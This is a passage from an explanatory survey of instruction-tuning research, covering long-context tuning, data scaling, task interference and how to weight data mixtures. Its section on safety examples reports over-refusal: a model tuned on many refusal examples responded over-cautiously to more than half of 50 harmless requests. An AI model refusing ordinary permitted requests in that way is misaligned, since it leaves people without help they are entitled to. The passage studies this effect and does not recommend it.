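Long documents show a similar pattern. ProLong, an 8-billion-parameter model, was trained on 40 billion tokens, including books and code repositories in stretches of up to 512,000 tokens, and then tuned on UltraChat, whose conversations average 1,200 tokens. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports the effect of adding synthetic examples with long inputs to the tuning data. These were designed to be 30% book summaries, with the rest questions about long texts.

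| Share of synthetic long examples | Summarisation score | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.1 | 55.7 |
| 1% | 41.5 | 54.1 |
| 3% | 39.5 | 53.5 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 53.9 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 43.3 |

In summarisation tests with inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, the model did best when every tuning example was short. Adding book summaries to fill the gap in long summaries made its summaries worse. The developers suggest that synthetic long examples helped models in earlier studies because those models had too little training on long text beforehand.

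The experiment is limited evidence about a missing task for two reasons. ProLong started from a Llama 3 model that was already instruction-tuned, and Meta's tuning data may have covered summarisation. A language model also wrote the long examples, and poor examples could have lowered the scores, though using a stronger model to write them didn't help. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) later reported slightly better results from ProLong's base model after combining UltraChat with the Tulu 3 mixture, so the original tuning data left some room for improvement.

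Bai and colleagues found the reverse for long answers. Their models wrote long answers only after being tuned on them. One likely reason is that tuning on short answers teaches a model to stop early, whereas tuning on short inputs doesn't teach it to ignore the rest of a long document. A developer who wants one-page summaries of long reports may therefore need plenty of long text in pretraining but few long tuning examples.

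### Reasoning improves with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that LIMA's tests mostly rewarded the style of a good chatbot. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of math, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly according to a power law:

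$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If *b* were 4, for example, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.19, raising a score of 40% to 48%. The power law fitted the results over the range they tested, but it can't hold indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

They also tuned two copies of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples each. The copy tuned on LIMA's data solved 14.7% of GSM8K's school math problems, while the copy tuned on GSM8K training problems solved 46.5%. GPT-4o still preferred the LIMA copy's answers on 84.4% of the problems, apparently because of their chatbot style, so a developer who relied on such preferences would have missed the difference in accuracy.

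Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. After training on 100 examples, the models had mostly learned the required format. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew from 100 examples to 1,000 and then to the full 7,500. This is evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough for every task, but it doesn't prove that the models learned new reasoning skills. They may have needed many examples to reliably use skills they already had.

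Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace this either-or question with a measurement. They ask how much information one must add to a model to reach a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here *P* is a program that can use the model θ, and the length of *P* includes any prompt, training examples or extra weights it contains. *C* is the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on task *T*. No one can compute this minimum exactly, so the researchers tried prompts, small training sets and extra weights, and kept the shortest programs that reached δ.

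The three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and larger programs added little. But the smallest model, SmolLM3, kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. A very small program can therefore produce most of the improvement, while the last few points take a very large one, which would explain why supporters and critics of the hypothesis both found evidence for their view.

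Whether training creates an ability or elicits an existing one also doesn't depend on the training method. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced alone, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it could already do. A developer can also use the two methods for different purposes. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that minimal instruction tuning was enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter model the form of an answer, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

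### Subjects that are rare in pretraining

If a model can only draw on what it learned earlier, missing data should do more harm in subjects that pretraining hardly covered. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built GURU, a set of 92,000 problems in math, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation problems, a model has to work out what a program will do without running it.

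The main comparison used 3,000 problems from each of six subjects to train Qwen2.5 base models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each copy of a model trained on one subject and was tested on all six. Scores on math, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other subjects. Scores on logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the model had trained on problems of the same kind.

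Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which probably included far more math, code and science. They cite earlier studies in which Qwen models got better at math after training with random or incorrect rewards, which can't have taught them any math. But they didn't measure how often each subject appeared in Qwen's pretraining data. Difficulty may also matter, because the harder math and coding tests gained less from training on other subjects than the easier ones did.

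They also checked whether training helped the models solve problems that the base models couldn't solve in many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Training it could raise its score on a single attempt just by making the solutions it already produces more likely.

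That seems to be what happened to the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a hard math competition. With 64 attempts, the base model did as well as the trained one. Zebra puzzles require combining clues to work out who lives where or owns what. On these, the trained models solved puzzles that their base models failed even with many attempts. This is better evidence of new ability, but Cheng and colleagues warn that such results vary with model size and with the settings used to generate answers.

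The full GURU-7B model scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles. Three other models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base, mostly on math and science, scored 1% or less. The full model had trained on thousands of these puzzles, so for this task at least, training on other kinds of reasoning didn't make up for the gap in the data.

### How many safety examples are enough

Refusing a harmful request takes little skill, so if tuning elicits abilities a model already has, a few examples should be enough to teach it when to refuse. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA on 20,000 general examples from Alpaca and added harmful requests with safe responses, mostly refusals, varying the number added from 100 to 2,000.

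Without the safety examples, 44 of the model's first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 100 examples reduced harmful responses, and adding 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the combined data) reduced them substantially. Scores on general tests barely changed.

The model had some relevant ability before training on any safety data. When the researchers asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, it usually gave a safe answer, but when they told it to write an argument for the same claim, it complied. The safety examples mostly had to teach it to apply a judgement it could already make to a new kind of request.

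But the model also learned to refuse too much. The researchers gave it 50 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as asking where to shoot a photo. When trained with 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of the data, it responded over-cautiously to more than half of these requests. Its scores on general tests were about the same, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. Training examples may need to match the form of a request as well as its subject, even when the desired response is a simple refusal.

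A developer who fills a gap by adding examples of one task should also test similar requests that need a different response. After adding summaries, for example, they could ask about one detail of a passage and check that the model answers the question instead of summarising the whole passage.

### How well a base model's scores predict its tuned scores

If tuning only brought out what a base model had learned, the best base models should usually become the best tuned ones. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, checked this with models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters. They pretrained each size on nine different data mixtures, tuned all the models on the same instruction data and tested them on 20 benchmarks before and after tuning.

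The correlation between a benchmark's nine scores before tuning and its nine scores after tuning, averaged across benchmarks, was 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. At 0.59, the base model's score accounts for about a third of the variation in the tuned model's score.

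The averages combine very different results for individual benchmarks. Science and common-sense benchmarks were fairly predictable, but the correlation was below 0.3 for WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For two other benchmarks, it was negative in the smaller models. With only nine models per size, the result for any single benchmark is imprecise.

Raghavendra and colleagues, however, found that the better base model for a task stayed better at every amount of tuning data. They compared well-known models that differed a great deal, whereas Fan and colleagues compared models that differed only in their pretraining data. A base model's score may therefore be a good guide for choosing between very different models but a poor one for similar models. Neither study tested summarisation, so they don't show whether how well a base model summarises predicts how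 well its tuned version does.

### Testing a particular gap

A developer can run a small experiment to find out which explanation fits a particular gap. Suppose a model summarizes meetings poorly. The developer would prompt the base model it was tuned from with several transcripts and good summaries of them, followed by a new transcript. If the base model summarizes the new transcript well, it already has the ability.

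The developer would then tune one copy of the base model on about 100 meeting summaries and another on 1,000 or more. A third copy, tuned on 1,000 unrelated examples, would show how much of the improvement comes just from learning to follow requests. Readers would score the summaries' faithfulness and choice of facts separately from their length and format, since format tends to improve first.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
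|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt are enough | The ability is present but unused | Add a small, varied set of summaries |
| The prompt fails, but 100 tuning examples work about as well as 1,000 | The ability is present but hard to prompt | Add a small set and check for side effects |
| Unrelated examples work as well as summaries | The model needed practice at following requests | Improve the general mixture |
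| Scores keep rising with more summaries | The model is learning the task, or needs many examples to do it reliably | Collect more good summaries |
| Nothing helps | The examples are poor, or the base model is too weak | Check the examples, then try another base model |

The test is better at choosing a remedy than at proving what the model knew. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, warn that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before tuning, and that accuracy may rise with more data in both cases. They propose measuring how much useful information the model takes from its training examples:

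$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The first term adds up the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example. The second is the expected total loss of the finished model, θ*, on the same number of new examples. If the losses on four examples were 9, 5, 3 and 3 bits, and the finished model averaged 3 bits per new example, the result would be 20 − 12 = 8 bits. Eliciting an ability should take less information than teaching it. Donoway and colleagues have so far supported the measure with proofs and toy models, but have not set a threshold that a developer could use.

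The answer may also depend on the kind of summary. GPT-3 needed only five examples in the prompt to write faithful summaries of short CNN and Daily Mail articles, which suggests that it already had the ability. A two-hour meeting is harder to summarize because the model has to follow several speakers and work out what they finally decided, and several full transcripts may not fit in the prompt. So for meetings, a failed prompt would be weak evidence that the ability is missing, and the comparison between the small and large tuning sets would matter more.

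## Do tasks trained together help or harm one another?

Adding a task to a mixture can raise or lower a model's performance on the other tasks. Training on task A may improve performance on task B even though training on B makes performance on A worse. A model trained on fewer kinds of task therefore sometimes does better on the one a developer cares most about, though it usually does worse on the others. Researchers can measure these effects for a given model and dataset, but they can't yet predict from a description of two tasks whether the tasks will interfere.

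### Eight kinds of question about the same papers

When researchers compare separate datasets, differences in subject and writing style can look like differences between tasks. Siboni and Rostami reduced this problem by making all their tasks from one source, 110 research papers on how the brain controls movement. GPT-5-mini turned passages from the papers into eight kinds of exercise:

- filling in a blank
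- multiple choice with one correct answer
- multiple choice with several correct answers
- matching terms to definitions
- defining a term
- explaining a cause
- answering a multi-hop question, which requires combining two pieces of evidence
- criticising a study's methods

The 88 oldest papers supplied the training examples and the 22 newest supplied the test questions.

Every run used exactly 6,000 training examples, divided equally among the chosen tasks (the sources), so adding a source left fewer examples of each of the others. The task being tested (the target) never appeared in the training data. The researchers trained each of the two main models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B, on 94 different mixtures of one to six sources. They repeated a smaller version of the experiment on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and ran the full version on a second set of texts about cancer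 treatment. Including later tests, there were 751 runs.

The developers had already instruction-tuned all of these models, so the results are more direct evidence about adding specialised data to a finished model than about tuning a base model for the first time.

To estimate what each source contributed, the researchers fitted an additive model:

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S} \beta_{S\to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon$$

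Here *y*_T(*M*) is accuracy on target *T* after training on mixture *M*, and *z*_S is 1 if the mixture includes source *S* and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of including that source, μ is a constant for the target, and ε is the error.

Suppose μ is 50% and three sources have effects of +4, +3 and −5 points. The model predicts 57% for training on the first two sources and 52% for training on all three. The researchers choose a mixture by keeping every source with a positive β, so here they would leave out the third.

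Adding up the separate effects of each source ignores any interaction between sources, but it still accounted for about three quarters of the variation in each target's accuracy on mixtures left out of the fit. Including an effect for every pair of sources raised this to about 84%.

### Help in one direction only

The table shows some of the effects on Qwen3-32B. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a source replaces an average source, so a negative figure means the source helped less than average or did harm.

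| Task A | Task B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Multi-hop questions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
| Definitions | Causal explanations | +2.49 | −2.25 |
| Causal explanations | Critiques | +3.11 | −2.37 |
| Multi-hop questions | Causal explanations | +10.71 | +2.55 |
| Critiques | Multi-hop questions | −9.72 | −3.85 |

Training on definitions made the model better at multi-hop questions, but adding multi-hop questions to a mixture of fixed size lowered its accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points.

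Two tasks had clearly opposite effects on each other, one helping and the other harming, in only 3 of the 28 pairs on Qwen3-32B and 4 on Mistral-24B. In about half of the pairs on each model, though, the effect was clearly stronger in one direction than in the other.

Siboni and Rostami define a target's interferer as the source that lowers accuracy on that target the most. On both models, critiques and multi-hop questions were each other's interferers. This is a problem for developers who choose training tasks by their similarity to the target. When the researchers selected sources for critiques this way, the selection always included multi-hop questions, and the resulting models scored 7 to 9 points lower than models trained on the mixtures chosen from measured effects.

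A similarity score can't represent the effects in the table because it is the same in both directions and is never negative for a harmful source task. The cause of the interference is still unknown. Answer length doesn't explain it, since definitions averaged 32 words and critiques 37, yet they had opposite effects on multi-hop questions.

### What a gain from more tasks proves

Wei and colleagues found that FLAN did better on unseen tasks as they added more task families, and several later studies found similar gains. These gains don't imply that a developer should include every available task. Siboni and Rostami prove a lemma that explains why, and the invented effects of +4, +3 and −5 illustrate it.

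| Sources in the mixture | Accuracy of each possible mixture | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One | 54%, 53%, 45% | 50.7% |
| Two | 57%, 49%, 48% | 51.3% |
| Three | 52% | 52.0% |

The best mixture has only two of the three sources, and dropping the third raises accuracy from 52% to 57%. Average accuracy still rises by about 0.7 points with each added source, which is the average of the three effects, so a researcher who plotted these averages would correctly report that more tasks helped on average.

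One might reply that variety has a benefit of its own, beyond what the particular tasks contribute. The lemma shows that this kind of data can't reveal such a benefit. If *d* is the number of sources in a mixture, then *d* is also the sum of all the *z*_S. In the invented case, one could lower the three effects to +3, +2 and −6 and add a bonus of 1 point per source, which comes to *d* points for the whole mixture:

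$$3z_1 + 2z_2 - 6z_3 + d = 4z_1 + 3z_2 - 5z_3$$

Both sides give the same prediction for every mixture, and one could hide a bonus of any other size in the same way. We therefore can't use these experiments to distinguish "more tasks help" from "the average task helps."

The measurements are consistent with this. Going from one source to six raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on causal explanations from 21.3% to 36.4%, but lowered it on definitions from 32.0% to 29.0%. Across 12 combinations of model, corpus and target, the change per added source had a correlation of 0.90 with the average source effect.

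Broad mixtures can still be a reasonable choice despite the lemma. Developers who don't know what users will ask for can't tell which tasks to drop, and a task that harms one target may help another. The lemma matters most for a developer who has a particular target and enough test data to measure how tasks affect it.

### Dropping the tasks that interfere

Siboni and Rostami tested their estimates by recording the gain they expected from each selected mixture before training on it. They compared these mixtures with an equal mixture of all seven available sources, using three runs of each. For multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B, their rule dropped critiques and both kinds of multiple choice. They predicted a gain of 9.9 points over the equal mixture and got 11.9, with accuracy rising from 22% to 34%. The equal mixture had added only about 2 points to the model's original 20%.

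On critiques, the same model scored 7% before training, 8% after the equal mixture and 16% after the selected one. The method was less useful for causal explanations, where the predicted gain was 2.6 points but the score fell by 0.9, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Across eight such comparisons, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 points, while assuming no change would have been off by 6.2.

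The gains came with lower accuracy on other tasks, by an average of 2.4 points compared with the equal mixture. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a tool that answers one kind of question, but it may not be for a general assistant.

Dropping sources also gave each remaining source more of the 6,000 examples, from about 857 each with seven sources to 1,500 each with four. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the benefit of removing a source that interferes from the benefit of having more examples from the others. One comparison suggests that quantity isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers used similarity to choose only three sources, each had 2,000 examples, at least as many as in the mixtures chosen by their own rule. Those models still scored 3.4 to 9.7 points lower on multi-hop questions and critiques than models trained on the rule's mixtures.

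The automated scoring is a more serious limitation. GPT-5-mini wrote the reference answers, and a program counted a written answer as correct if its similarity to the reference was above 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical. No person checked the answers. Two answers can use similar words and still disagree about a fact, so the scores at least partly measure agreement with GPT-5-mini's wording.

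The number of sentences in an answer also affected whether it passed. The program compared answers both whole and sentence by sentence, so an answer of several sentences had two chances to pass, while a one-sentence answer usually had one. On Mistral-24B, 94.4% of critiques from the equal mixture had more than one sentence, compared with 0.2% from the selected mixture. The selected mixture's gain of 8.6 points disappeared when the researchers counted only one-sentence answers, although few of the equal mixture's answers had only one sentence. The large gains on multi-hop questions stayed almost the same under this check, and they are the most convincing result in the study.

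The method would suit summarisation. A developer could leave summaries out of the training data to learn which other tasks improve summarisation, then add them to see how they affect the other tasks. On Qwen3-32B, 24 runs achieved 96% of the gain from the full set of mixtures and took about 22 hours on one AI training processor. Scoring summaries well would probably be harder than doing the runs.

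### Do the same effects appear in other models?

If each model responded differently to the same data, developers would have to repeat these measurements for every new model. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. The study used 12 base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, each developed with a focus on English, Chinese or Japanese. Of 1,070 training runs, 1,059 finished. Each run in the main experiment used 1,000 examples from one of ten datasets. The reported results mainly cover ten of the models on 12 benchmarks.

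Alpaca and UltraChat, two general sets of synthetic instructions and conversations, improved most scores. Math datasets mostly helped on math tests, while the coding dataset Magicoder helped on a wider range of tests. LIMA's carefully chosen examples brought no large gains. FLAN data lowered scores on most benchmarks, but not on Natural Questions, whose training questions were in one of the FLAN sets.

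This result concerns only part of FLAN. Harada and colleagues used three small sets drawn from its question-answering, reading and common-sense tasks, with no summaries or translations. A base model trained ten times on each of 1,000 mostly short answers may learn to answer everything briefly, as BLOOMZ and T0 tended to do. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using these tasks alone, but weak evidence against including them in a broad mixture.

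Harada and colleagues also looked for a property of a dataset that would predict how much it helps. The best predictor was perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Datasets on which the base model had lower perplexity tended to bring larger gains. (If a model gives every token a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4.) Similarity in meaning between a dataset and a benchmark predicted gains poorly, with a correlation of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

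The researchers think low-perplexity data require less unlearning. This fits the view that tuning mostly brings out what a model can already do, but the evidence is a correlation across ten datasets that also differ in format, subject and source. Discarding high-perplexity data could also leave gaps unfilled, because examples of a form of answer may have high perplexity precisely because the model rarely produces that form. Subject still mattered in the obvious cases, since math data were the best preparation for math tests.

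The effects of a dataset varied considerably between models, with some models gaining from almost every dataset and others from very few. Two datasets could have similar effects on one model and conflicting effects on another. Harada and colleagues conclude that developers need strategies suited to each model.

Siboni and Rostami reach nearly the opposite conclusion and call transfer "a property of the data". Their main estimates for Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B correlated at 0.88, and those for the four smaller Qwen3 models correlated with the 32B model's at 0.76 to 0.92. When they trained the smaller models on the mixtures selected for the largest, those mixtures beat the equal mixture in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 4.4 points.

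The two experiments differ in ways that probably explain much of this disagreement:

| | Harada and colleagues | Siboni and Rostami |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ten separate datasets | Eight tasks made from the same papers |
| Each run | Mainly one dataset | Usually several tasks sharing 6,000 examples |
| Models | Base models from many developers | Already tuned models from two families |
| Tests | 12 public benchmarks | New questions of the same eight kinds |

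Results can differ more between models when the tasks come from separate datasets, because one model may have seen plenty of text like UltraChat in pretraining and another very little. By contrast, GPT-5-mini wrote all eight neuroscience tasks from the same papers. Agreement also depends on which models are compared. Five of the six models in the newer study belong to the Qwen3 family, and Harada and colleagues also found strong agreement within families.

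Chance may account for some of the rest. Each neuroscience estimate uses dozens of mixtures, while the larger survey estimates the effect of one dataset on one model from far fewer runs. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a few lucky answers can look like a difference between models.

The studies' findings also differ less than their conclusions do. Harada and colleagues found broadly similar patterns across models, despite the exceptions. In the newer study, 10 of the 21 effects on the three hardest tasks changed sign in at least one model, and mixtures selected separately for each smaller model gained 6.5 points on average instead of 4.4. A developer could reasonably start from effects measured on a related model, then recheck the largest ones.

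Applying the neuroscience estimates to different data is riskier. On the texts about cancer treatment, the effects correlated with those estimates at only 0.55 for Qwen3-32B and 0.28 for Mistral-24B. The cancer corpus had about a tenth as many test questions and much less training data, so the drop may partly reflect noise. A direct test of the disagreement would train the ten base models from the larger survey on the neuroscience mixtures.

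### Adding data or dividing a budget

Adding a second task can harm performance on a target task by replacing some of the target task's examples or by training the model toward different behavior. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, tuned LLaMA models on math solutions, programming tasks and general conversations with ChatGPT, either separately or together. The combined set kept all the examples from each source, which ruled out the first kind of harm.

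The table gives scores for the models with 7 and 33 billion parameters. Math is the percentage correct on GSM8K, code the percentage correct on HumanEval, and chat the MT-Bench score, which GPT-4 assigns out of 10.

| Training data | Math, 7B / 33B | Code, 7B / 33B | Chat, 7B / 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 11.1 / 26.1 | 10.4 / 24.3 | 5.88 / 6.63 |
| Math only | 49.1 / 57.9 | 6.7 / 15.5 | 2.53 / 3.18 |
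| Code only | 4.5 / 6.1 | 18.4 / 26.8 | 4.30 / 4.18 |
| All three together | 47.5 / 56.7 | 14.6 / 18.9 | 5.76 / 6.07 |
| Math and code, then conversations | 32.6 / 44.2 | 15.2 / 24.4 | 6.02 / 6.43 |
| The same, with a little math and code kept in | 41.9 / 56.4 | 17.7 / 25.0 | 6.08 / 6.73 |

Training on all three kinds of data together gave lower scores than training on each one separately. The combined set kept every example, so this looks like real interference. Most of the losses were small. The 7B model's drop in coding amounts to about six problems out of 164, and the 13B model improved at coding, from 17.1% to 19.5%. Training on only one kind of data hurt the other abilities far more than mixing hurt any of them.

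Mixing the datasets generally helped when only 1/256 of each was used. Dong and colleagues conclude that different kinds of data help one another when examples are scarce and conflict when they are plentiful. They also found that the math score depended on the amount of math data and hardly at all on the number of conversations mixed in.

Coding was more sensitive to the other data, probably because some of the conversations already contained code. When the researchers removed conversations about code or math, reducing that dataset from about 86,000 examples to 63,000, the conflict at full size weakened. They suggest that code in the conversations differed in format from the programming dataset and acted as noise. Similar material also interfered with training on multi-hop questions and critiques.

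Training in stages avoided some of the conflict but caused forgetting. When the 7B model was trained on conversations last, its math score fell to 32.6%. Keeping 1/256 of the math and code examples in the last stage raised the math score to 41.9% without lowering the chat score. For code, that is about 80 of roughly 20,000 examples. Scialom and colleagues had found a similar benefit from mixing 1% of T0's old data into its later training.

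Siboni and Rostami also tested the effect of order by training on one source and then another. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 points higher on multi-hop questions when it trained on critiques before definitions than when it trained on the same examples in the reverse order. But their rule for predicting the better order worked for only one of five pairs of tasks, so a developer would have to test the order as well as the mixture.

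Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, seem to contradict the finding that mixing helps when data are scarce. They compared every combination of five tasks (programming, math, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing) at several training budgets. One or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and three worked best with larger ones.

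The difference probably comes from whether the total number of examples was fixed. Dong and colleagues added examples when they added a task, so even their smallest mixture had more data than any of its parts. When the total is fixed, adding a second task halves the examples for the first. With 500 examples, five tasks get 100 each, which may be too few to learn any of them well. A larger total can support more tasks before this becomes a problem.

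Siboni and Rostami point out that the result doesn't establish an ideal number of tasks, because the average effect of a task may change as the budget grows. Which tasks were combined mattered in this study too, since programming and math helped each other while programming and creative writing interfered. Jung and Jung tested the models on the same five tasks used in training, so their findings concern tasks in the mixture rather than ones missing from it.

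### Training on math alone

Math makes up much of open mixtures such as Tulu 3. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models already trained to reason and found that gains in math often didn't carry over to other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while instruction-tuned models often lost some.

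Those models differed in many ways, and the measure used to compare them can mislead. It divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain on math tests:

$$\text{TI} = 100\times\frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on math tests}}$$

A test on which the original model scored very low can dominate the average. In the researchers' follow-up experiment, one model got an index of 741 for other kinds of reasoning. Almost all of this came from a planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. The model got worse on two of the other three tests.

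The follow-up experiment is more informative because it held the base model and the problems constant. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 47,000 math problems in three ways. The first two used instruction tuning on a larger Qwen model's solutions that reached correct answers, one with extended reasoning and the other without it. The third used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers. Each figure below is the average of four test scores.

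| Version of Qwen3-14B | Math | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28 | 30 | 46 |
| Tuned on extended reasoning | 50 | 45 | 21 |
| Tuned on shorter solutions | 32 | 44 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 54 | 51 | 53 |

(The paper prints an average of 60 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.)

Both kinds of tuning improved reasoning outside math on average. Scores fell on tasks such as answering questions in a conversation and following exact instructions, where the score dropped from 69% to about 42%. On HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a text contains invented information, the tuned models scored only 2% to 3%, much worse than guessing. The models were probably failing to answer in the required form, so these scores don't show that they lost the ability to judge a text.

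One of the paper's examples supports this. Tuning on extended reasoning made the model much more likely to use words like "Hmm" and "Wait", which belong in a worked math solution, when writing a job resignation email. In its response, 158 tokens ranked differently than in the base model, compared with 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning preserves general ability because it changes the model less. A model learning from its own solutions stays close to what it would already write, while learning from another model's solutions can change its writing more. The researchers compared the models' next-token probabilities before and after training. On IFEval, the shift was about 15 times larger after tuning on shorter solutions than after reinforcement learning. That agrees with their explanation, but it doesn't show that the larger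 shift caused the lower scores.

The comparison is also harsher than ordinary instruction tuning, because the training data contained only math. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the 7B model's chat score was 2.53 after training on math alone and 5.76 when the mixture also included conversations, while its math score barely changed. Most of the harm therefore came from the missing conversations. Whether adding conversations would work as well for Qwen3-14B is untested, and none of the 12 benchmarks in that model's experiment tests summarization. A developer who adds a large amount of math to a general mixture should therefore compare summaries from before and after the change, including their length and format, even if scores on other reasoning tests have gone up.

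## How should each task's share of the data be set?

Adding a large math dataset to a mixture lowers the share of every other task. Most developers start from a simple rule based on the size of each dataset and then adjust the shares by hand. Several research teams have tried to calculate the shares instead. Their methods often beat the simple rules by a point or two, but sometimes do worse.

### Three simple rules

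Under equal shares, every dataset has the same chance of supplying the next training example. Under proportional shares, a dataset's chance depends on its size, which has the same effect as pooling all the data and drawing at random. The third rule puts a cap on proportional shares by counting any larger dataset as if it were only a certain size. If dataset *k* has *n*_k examples and the cap is *K*, its share is

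$$w_k = \frac{\min(n_k, K)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, K)}$$

The table applies the rules to datasets of 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 examples. The cap is 3,000, the one FLAN used.

| Rule | 100,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Proportional | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| Proportional, capped at 3,000 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |

Suppose the model trains on 30,000 examples, counting repeats. With equal shares, it trains on each example in the smallest dataset about ten times and may start to memorise them. With proportional shares, it trains on only about 270 of them, which may be too few to learn the task. With the cap, about 4,300 of the 30,000 come from the smallest dataset, so each of its examples is used about four times. Wei and colleagues also limited each dataset to 30,000 examples, so most of the largest dataset here would never enter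 the training data.

Proportional shares also depend on whether the developer counts examples or tokens, and the difference is large for summarisation. *ADAPT* (Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh, 2025) lists the sizes of 20 task types from Super-NaturalInstructions. Summarisation has the fewest examples, 59,200 out of about 4 million, but the fourth-largest number of tokens. Its proportional share would be 1.5% of the mixture by examples or 9.5% by tokens, while equal shares would give it 5%. Most of those tokens are presumably in the documents being summarised, so a loss computed only on responses would include few of them.

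### Adjusting shares by hand

Developers of open mixtures often work by trial and error. They find good data for one skill at a time, combine the datasets, test the tuned model and change the amounts if a skill falls behind. Tulu 3's developers, for instance, named the skills they wanted and then collected or generated data for each. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) reports that math ended up with about half of the tokens.

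*SMART* (Renduchintala, Bhatia and Ramakrishnan, 2024) describes how two earlier teams chose their shares. OPT-IML's developers tried mixing their source collections in different proportions. Flan 2022's developers removed one collection at a time to see what it contributed, then set the shares by judgement: 40% for the original FLAN data, 32% for T0's, 20% for Super-NaturalInstructions, 5% for step-by-step reasoning and 3% for dialogue.

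Testing after each change can reveal side effects. For example, school math scores fell by about 4 points when SmolLM2's developers added three datasets. But if no test covers a skill, a developer may not notice when its share of the data shrinks, as the share of FLAN prompts did between Tulu 3 and OLMo 3.

There are also too many possible mixtures to try all of them. Six skills can be mixed in 11,628 ways if each gets at least 5% of the data and shares are set in steps of 5%.

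### Predicting the loss from small runs

Li and colleagues look for the shares that minimise the predicted loss on held-out examples. They divide the data into domains, such as math, code and general instruction following. For domain *i*, the predicted loss is

$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i + k_i\,(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

*N*ᵢ is the number of training tokens from the domain and *N* is the total. The term with *k* and α converts all the other data into an equivalent amount of data from domain *i*. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, while *C* and β set how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it falls. The full procedure has five steps:

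1. Take the same number of tokens from each domain, tune the model on them and record its loss on held-out examples from each domain.
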